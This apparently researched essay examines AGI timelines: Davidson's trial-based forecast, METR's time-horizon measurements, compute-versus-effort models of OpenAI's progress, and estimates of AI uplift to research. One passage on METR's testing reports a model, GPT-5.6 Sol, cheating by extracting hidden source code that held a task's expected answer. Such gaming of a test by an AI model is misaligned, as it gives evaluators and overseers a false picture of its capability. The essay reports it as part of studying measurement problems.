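Faster growth adds failures to the past, which lowers the forecast, and trials to the future, which raises it. The second effect is stronger here because the failures are weak evidence compared with the 1,265 trials in the prior. But if growth has been constant since 1956, the past always contains four times as many trials as the next 16 years, so even very fast growth could not push the forecast above 20%, the figure from Laplace's rule.

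The forecast also assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing. If it had stopped growing at the end of 2020, total researcher-years would still have increased, but by a smaller percentage each year. The next 16 years would have contained about 99 trials instead of 168, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 4.9%.

### Counting compute

When Davidson counts the history in compute, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to train an AI system. To set the first-trial probability, Davidson uses Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study to estimate how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of researcher-years. The 44-fold fall in compute that they measured over seven years is about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so one doubling of research appeared to be worth about five doublings of compute.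 Davidson therefore multiplies the 1,265 trials in the prior by five, which gives 6,325.

Davidson counted past trials starting from the compute that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on the compute for GPT-3. For the future, Davidson assumed the price would fall another hundredfold and considered spending of either $100 million or $100 billion on the largest training run in 2036.

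| Trial definition | Trials in the prior | Failed by 2020 | Expected 2021–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 299 | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| 1% rise in researcher-years | 1,265 | 671 | 168 | 8% |
| 1% rise in compute, $100 million run | 6,325 | 4,090 | 770 | 7% |
| 1% rise in compute, $100 billion run | 6,325 | 4,090 | 1,470 | 12% |

With equal weight on the two spending levels, the compute clock gives about 9.5%, only slightly more than the researcher-year clock gives. Davidson gets the 15% figure by averaging this result with three others that take their scale from biology.

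One of the three versions assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, Davidson's estimate of the computation a human brain performs in 30 years. It gives a forecast of about 12%. Another assumes an even chance by 10^41 operations, an estimate for the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution. This version assumes that AGI is far harder to build, yet its forecast is higher, about 17%, because it starts counting only at 10^21 operations, enough to run a brain for two weeks. GPT-3 had passed that level by a factor of only about 300, so few trials had failed. The third version also starts at 10^21 operations. It spreads most of the probability evenly, on a log scale, between there and 10^41 operations, and gives 22%.

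Much of the difference between 8% and 15% therefore comes from starting the count later, and not from counting compute instead of researchers.

### Davidson's results by clock

Davidson reports that changing how a trial is defined can raise the forecast two- to fourfold. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for low, central and high first-trial probabilities.

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
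|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

A late start means one in 2000, about when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as Davidson's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimates the brain has. A late start already has half the weight in the central and high figures for compute.

Counting in calendar years requires the least speculation. It also deserves more weight from anyone who chose the first-trial probability with a fast-growing field in mind, because counting in researcher-years or compute would include that growth a second time. Those two measures use more information about the field, but they rely on less certain steps, such as the exchange rate between research and compute. Another reason to count in compute is that many researchers regard it as a main driver of progress.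 Davidson found these considerations about equally persuasive and gave each measure an initial weight of 30%, with the remaining 10% on the possibility that AGI can't be built at all.

The weight on each version then changes according to the probability it gave to there being no AGI by 2020. On the inputs above, that probability was 82% (299/363) for the calendar version, 65% for researcher-years and 61% for compute. Three versions that began with equal weight would therefore end with about 40%, 31% and 29%, a slight shift toward the calendar version. After a similar adjustment, Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

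### Is a year really a trial?

An obvious objection to treating each year as a fresh, all-or-nothing chance at AGI is that researchers build on earlier work, and the first attempts at an invention may have no chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have produced an electric light bulb, however many of them had tried, but by the late nineteenth century there were dozens of designs. Thomas Edison's search for a good filament, however, did resemble repeated trials, since he tested thousands of plant materials, each with a small chance of success. A model of repeated trials can therefore describe a short search well even if it poorly describes the decades that led up to it.

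According to Epoch AI's guide, the true chance of success per trial is constant in the model. Each failure lowers only the forecaster's estimate of that chance, so a falling estimate does not mean that AGI is getting harder to build. A constant chance is unrealistic, and Epoch AI lists it among the method's main weaknesses.

Davidson concedes the point and replies that a more realistic model gives similar answers. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, and keep the chance of AGI within 100 years at 25%. Each breakthrough then needs a 50% chance within 100 years, which means a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of having both after 64 years is (64/163)², or 15.4%, and after 80 years it is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is

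(0.200 − 0.154) / (1 − 0.154) = 5.4%.

With 100 breakthroughs, the figure is 6.9%. Success in the first few years becomes very unlikely, as it should, but the lost probability moves to later decades and the forecast for 2036 rises a little. Models that require the steps to come in a fixed order behave much the same way. Davidson expects that any reasonable alternative would change the result by less than a factor of two, but admits the argument for this isn't conclusive.

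The reply works only for a forecaster who does not know how many breakthroughs are still missing. In the example with two, the forecaster would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8.9% if they knew that only one remained, and at 0.8% (0.089²) if they knew that both did. Knowing how many remain can therefore change the forecast elevenfold, more than any change of clock in Davidson's table. Davidson deliberately excludes such information because people disagree about how far AI has come, and presents the result as a starting point.

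### Poor data and pooled effort

Davidson found no data on the number of AI researchers over time, so the growth rate has to come from indirect evidence. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. According to the OECD, publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten of those years. A 2017 estimate of 200,000 researchers worldwide would mean growth of 17% a year if there were ten in 1956. With growth anywhere from 3% to 21%, the central forecast ranges from 3.2% to 11%. The assumed growth of a typical field is just as debatable. Davidson notes that small fields may grow faster than research as a whole, and raising this assumption from 4.3% to 8.6% lowers the forecast from 8% to 5.1%.

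The exchange rate between research and compute comes from a single study of image recognition, and later work on language models suggests a different rate. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, which amounts to ten halvings in seven years. If total researcher-years again doubled once in that time, a doubling of research would be worth ten doublings of compute instead of five. The forecast with a $100 million training run would then fall from 7% to 4.4%, because each increase in compute would count for less compared with research.

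All three clocks also measure the field as a whole, ignoring how it is divided among groups. A calendar year counts the same whether one laboratory is working or a thousand. The researcher-year clock adds up everyone's time, whether they share their results, keep them secret or solve the same problem twice. Davidson replies that parallel work has diminishing returns in every field, and since the method compares AI only with typical research, a discount for parallel work would apply equally to both and cancel out. That is right if AI groups duplicate one another's work about as much as other researchers do. If they duplicate more, perhaps because competing companies publish less, then 11% growth in staff brings less progress than it would elsewhere and the forecast is too high.

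The compute clock measures the field's effort only by the size of its largest training run. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^24 operations. If ten groups each complete another run of that size, no trials occur, but if one group spends the same total on a single run of 10^25, there are 231 trials. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute that goes into AI research, but chose the largest run because it is easier to measure and forecast. As a result, all the progress towards AGI that this clock measures comes from whichever group is training the largest model.

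### The forecast since 2021

Training compute has grown faster than Davidson expected. The path to a $100 million run in 2036 implies growth of about 1.6-fold a year, and the path to a $100 billion run implies 2.5-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts actual growth for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the 16 years of growth on the lower path would take less than five years, and the 16 years on the higher path would take about nine.

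A newer problem with the researcher-year clock is that it counts only people. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration in October 2026. If AI does a growing share of the research, human researcher-years increasingly understate the effort going into the field.

Most other forecasts of the time were higher. Davidson mentions surveys of AI researchers and a draft model by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, which estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI system. The Median Group's insight-based model was lower, at 15% by 2100 compared with Davidson's 20%. More recent work, such as Tadepalli's simulations, covers what happens once AI automates AI research, a possibility that models with a constant chance per trial leave out.

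Davidson's method also gives different results now that more years have passed. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Faster growth in compute offsets some of that fall. If compute grows fivefold a year from 2021 to 2026 without producing AGI, and 2.5-fold a year after that, the first six years add about 970 failed trials and the next ten add about 920 new trials. The compute clock then gives a 7.5% chance of AGI by 2036, within the 7% to 12% range it gave in 2021.

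METR's time horizon has grown from seconds to hours since 2019, but Davidson's method counts those years as failures like any others. Its estimate of an 8% chance of AGI is therefore a poor guide in late 2026, when forecasters have much better evidence than the fact that nobody has succeeded yet.

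## OpenAI's task horizon and its compute: research effort as the clock

Davidson had only one fact about results, that nobody had built AGI. METR measures a time horizon for each model it tests, so an analyst can plot the horizon against time or against the resources used for research, and compare the two plots. For OpenAI, both are close to straight lines on a log scale, but they lead to very different forecasts because OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028.

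### How fast the horizon doubles

METR estimates a model's 50% horizon by running the model six times on every task, fitting a logistic curve that relates success to the time human experts needed, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In March 2025, METR reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026).

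| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The trend since 2019 didn't change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The recent trend became steeper, although the old and new estimates cover mostly the same models. On the new tasks, the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The ratio between their horizons therefore grew from 16 to 59, and since the models came out 21 months apart, the doubling time between them fell from 5.2 months to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it considers a natural result of choosing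 tasks without a rigid rule. In March 2026, it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

The long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those, so the rest rely on estimates. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

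Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

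Horizons are also much shorter on ordinary work than on METR's suite, where Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours. Naam estimates from company data that 80% horizons are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using contractors who start with little knowledge of the project, so they take longer than a company's own experts would.

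### OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared OpenAI's time horizon with its compute. They used the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate its yearly spending on training runs and experiments, excluding the cost of serving customers. They then converted dollars into operations, partly by guessing at chips, prices and how fully OpenAI used its hardware. Compute and the time horizon both grew roughly exponentially, at almost the same rate.

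To explain the match, the researchers assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and efficiency A. If every 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth of the horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Their estimate of γ is 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454). Efficiency improves through research effort, so they also need a rule relating the two.

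### A law of research

The rule comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ.

E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much more progress a larger effort brings at any one time, and β determines how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. (In the Poisson model, λ stood for a rate of advances, but here it is a fixed exponent.)

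Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth of A = c · E^λ / A^β.

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. In the long run, therefore,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If efficiency grows faster than this, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and efficiency growth slows, while if efficiency grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. Near the long-run rate, the remaining gap halves in the doubling time of E divided by λ. If effort doubles every seven months, the gap halves in seven months when λ is 1 and in 14 months when it is 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues assume the adjustment takes only months and ignore it, which is safer if λ is near 1.

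Davidson's formula A = k·R^m is a special case of the equation. When λ is 1 and A has risen far above its starting value, A^β is proportional to the total effort so far, so Davidson's m is 1/β.

Whitfill and colleagues measure research effort by experimental compute because they think compute limits progress more than labour does. If compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is γ(1 + λ/β) times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

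### Two clocks, one history

Steady growth makes it impossible to tell from the trend alone whether time or effort is the better clock. If effort grows at a constant rate g, then

ln E(t) = ln E(0) + g·t,

so the logarithm of effort is just the date on another scale. Any straight line that fits the horizon against the date fits it equally well against log effort, with the same errors. More years of steady growth wouldn't help. The two clocks separate only when the growth of effort changes.

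Suppose a company's 50% horizon is 10 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. Compute and both horizons double every six months. After two years, compute growth slows to one doubling a year. The calendar clock predicts that the horizons will keep doubling every six months, while the effort clock predicts that they will also slow to one doubling a year.

| Milestone | Calendar clock | Effort clock | Delay |
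|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours at 50% success | 2 years | 2 years | none |
| 160 hours at 80% success | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 640 hours at 50% success | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 640 hours at 80% success | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow period. The forecasts for OpenAI follow the same pattern. Whitfill and colleagues used the company's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue. OpenAI would then reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

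### Does compute drive the horizon?

The trend can't show that compute drives the horizon, so the researchers compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share nearly the same methods but differ in compute. The researchers inferred most of these models' horizons from other benchmarks. Log horizon rose roughly linearly with log compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within combinations of family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for the balance between model size and data.

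This supports the first half of the argument, that more training compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same. It doesn't test whether experimental compute is what improves the methods. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

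Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. With about two-thirds of the weight on labour and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Acceleration is a more serious problem for the model, which assumes that the horizon grows at a constant rate. On METR's new tasks, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, a growth rate 2.2 times that of the whole period. OpenAI's compute shows no comparable acceleration in the researchers' data. Either something besides the growth of total compute made the horizon grow faster, or the change in tasks exaggerated the acceleration. One possible cause is a shift of compute into reinforcement learning, which could also explain Anthropic's speed-up.

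The horizon also appears to be ahead of both forecasts. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's capability index, that the best available models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, a little over two doublings away. Even at the old pace of one doubling every 196 days, models would reach that length in early 2028. Todd's estimate is an extrapolation from an index, not a direct measurement, but it makes the 2033 forecast look late.

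The forecast also assumes that OpenAI learns only from its own experiments, but its efficiency depends partly on methods that other groups developed. This assumption makes no difference if compute growth slows at every company at once. If it slows only at OpenAI, the company can keep adopting ideas from elsewhere, and the growth of its task horizon should slow by less than the model predicts.

### Duplicated work

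When λ is 1, ten times the effort makes progress ten times as fast at first. When λ is 0.5, the same increase makes progress only 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5), because people working at the same time repeat one another's experiments or start work that a colleague's result would have made unnecessary. Making researchers faster avoids this loss. A team that does everything 2.5 times as fast makes progress 2.5 times as fast, but matching that by hiring would take 6.25 times as many people (2.5^(1/0.5)).

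An analyst can estimate the ratio λ/β from a history of steady growth, but not either exponent separately. For example, λ = 1 with β = 1.05 gives a ratio of 0.95, and so does λ = 0.5 with β = 0.53. Telling these cases apart requires a sudden change in effort. A tenfold jump would initially multiply the pace by 10 in the first case and by 3.2 in the second. Efficiency would eventually be about 8.9 times (10^0.95) as high as without the jump in both cases, but it would take longer to get there in the second.

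Whether secrecy between groups lowers λ depends on how the field grows. Suppose one group is the whole field, and total effort then rises tenfold. If that group becomes ten times as large, its pace rises by a factor of 10^λ. If nine new groups of the same size appear instead and nobody shares anything, each group moves at the old pace. The frontier then moves faster only because the luckiest of ten groups does better than a typical one, so λ for the whole field would be close to zero. If all ten groups shared everything immediately, the field would behave like one large group.

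AI research falls between these extremes, since methods spread through papers, departing staff and distillation. Knowledge of what failed probably spreads less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that two leading contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The speedrun's public history lists successful records, so a newcomer could easily try the same failed ideas again. Competing companies that also hide their successes should duplicate even more work, which would make total effort a poorer guide to the field's progress than to one company's.

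A METR survey offers weak evidence about λ. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. If λ is 0.5, someone who answers two months to the first question should answer four copies to the second. METR expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months but found no clear sign of this. The respondents apparently didn't expect much duplication, although they were imagining a few extra colleagues rather than a field ten times as large.

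### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress also gets harder to make as a technology advances, even if nobody duplicates any work, and the exponent β describes this effect. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, compared the growth of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The density of computer chips had kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so progress per researcher had fallen by the same factor.

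Some of that fall could reflect crowding. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers amount to only 4.2 times the effective effort. In that case, harder ideas explain a 4.2-fold fall, and crowding explains the rest.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, surveys ways to estimate these exponents for software. It estimates that λ/β is somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Whitfill and colleagues take a newer estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI from a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill.

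Whether λ/β is just below or just above 1 matters if AI systems take over the research. Suppose AI labour were the only input and grew in proportion to efficiency, because better methods let the same chips do more research. Replacing E with A in the law makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows unless something else adds to effort. When labour has only two-thirds of the weight, as in the estimate for OpenAI, the figure to compare with 1 falls to 0.64 (0.95 × 0.67), and better software alone wouldn't sustain an acceleration.

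Neither figure is reliable, because the ratio λ/β depends on how fast training efficiency grows, which is uncertain. In the long run, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. If effort triples every year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives a ratio of 1, while Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold gives 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3). Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency, with an interval from about 2 to 37.

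### When AI does part of the research

Researcher-years were a reasonable measure of labour while people did all the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. By then, the median researcher was using agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same data, reports that agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day.

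To convert this into research effort, an analyst has to decide how much human work a day of agent work equals. If it equals a full day, effort per researcher rose from 1.5 to 6.7 days, or about 4.5-fold. If it equals a tenth of a day, effort rose from 1.05 to 1.57 days, or 1.5-fold. A single conversion rate is also too simple, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Most of the researchers who described the ideas behind OpenAI's latest models credited those ideas mainly to people.

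The same account gives a rough check on the results. On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, the company's frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in an Epoch AI estimate that starts in late 2024. The first rate is 1.17 times the second, a far smaller increase than the one in agent work. But much of the increase in agent work was recent, so it would hardly affect a slope that begins in August 2025, and the two rates come from different versions of the index.

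Experiments could in principle measure the exchange rate, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) offered developers $50 an hour to take part in a trial that randomly assigned their tasks to be done with or without AI. A growing share said they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the largest expected gains.

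METR's expenditure horizon avoids the exchange rate by measuring human labour, agents and experiments in dollars. That works for the speedrun, where every contributor pursues the same target, but a company would still have to decide how much each research result was worth.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa concludes from this figure that coding agents alone probably made the average researcher more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

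The simplest version uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs several inputs:

research output = code^s × other work^(1−s).

Here s is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with anything else. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times the research output. The result depends heavily on s. Research output would grow 1.87-fold if s were 30%, 2-fold if it were one third, and 4.3-fold if it were 70%.

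The formula also makes an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. If the two are strong complements, extra code is worth little without more of everything else, but if they are close substitutes, researchers can replace other work with code. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. Kwa calculated what different elasticities would imply, given that code output rose eightfold and that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

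| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 3 (substitutes) | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

The final column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding and put the time saved into other work, so the speed-up per hour must be very large to produce eight times the code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

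The near-perfect balance is a coincidence. If M is the factor by which code output rose, a small change in the elasticity changes the logarithm of the gain in proportion to

(ln M)²/2 − ln M,

which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08. At M = 20 it would be 1.5, and raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 would increase the estimated gain by about 20%. The argument will therefore become less robust if code output keeps growing.

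### What eight times the code may leave out

The eightfold figure counts lines of code, and each line may now contribute less than it used to. AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code. When Kwa assumes a smaller speedup for critical code, the research gain falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, completed tasks contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much added code when AI was allowed, based on ten developers. Adjusting for the central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the research gain to between 1.84 and 2.08.

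Researchers also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page at METR for watching agents run. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and a 1.6-fold research gain. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time rationally, but they may write extra code because it has become fun. The total may also include a lot of code for commercial products, which can help Anthropic's business without helping its research.

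Kwa replies that code output per person rose from 2.5 times to 8 times the old level in about half a year. Most code was already AI-written at the start of that period, so more verbose code can't explain much of the later rise. AI may also help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5.

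This reply works well against the objection about length but not against the one about value, because people will write more code for small benefits as code becomes easier to produce. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess for Anthropic, that AI is equivalent to making employees about 1.55 times as fast.

Research also needs compute, so a 2.5-fold gain for researchers would speed up the whole company's progress by less than 2.5 times. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this rule, a 2.5-fold gain in labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.66 (2.5^0.55), and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain in labour. The factor of 1.66 is close to the 1.67 implied by METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic, but that estimate is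 for October and depends on equally uncertain judgements.

### Speed and value

METR's survey also shows the difference between more code and more research. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the wording of the question. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard is worth only half an hour of the researcher's usual work. An effort clock based on speed would count ten hours, while one based on value would count half an hour.

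Answers about value may be too high as well. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees, who know how badly people have misjudged such gains before, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented in the sample.

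OpenAI asked its research staff, in separate questions, how much of their team's compute and how much of its headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. Under Greenblatt's rule, losing 30% of compute cuts the pace of research to 85% of its former level (0.7^0.45), so the agents would be equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.17. Losing 40% of labour cuts the pace to 76% (0.6^0.55), which implies a speed-up of about 1.32. The two speed-ups should be equal if the rule is right and the staff judged both trades correctly. Both are well below the 1.66 that follows from Kwa's estimate for Anthropic.
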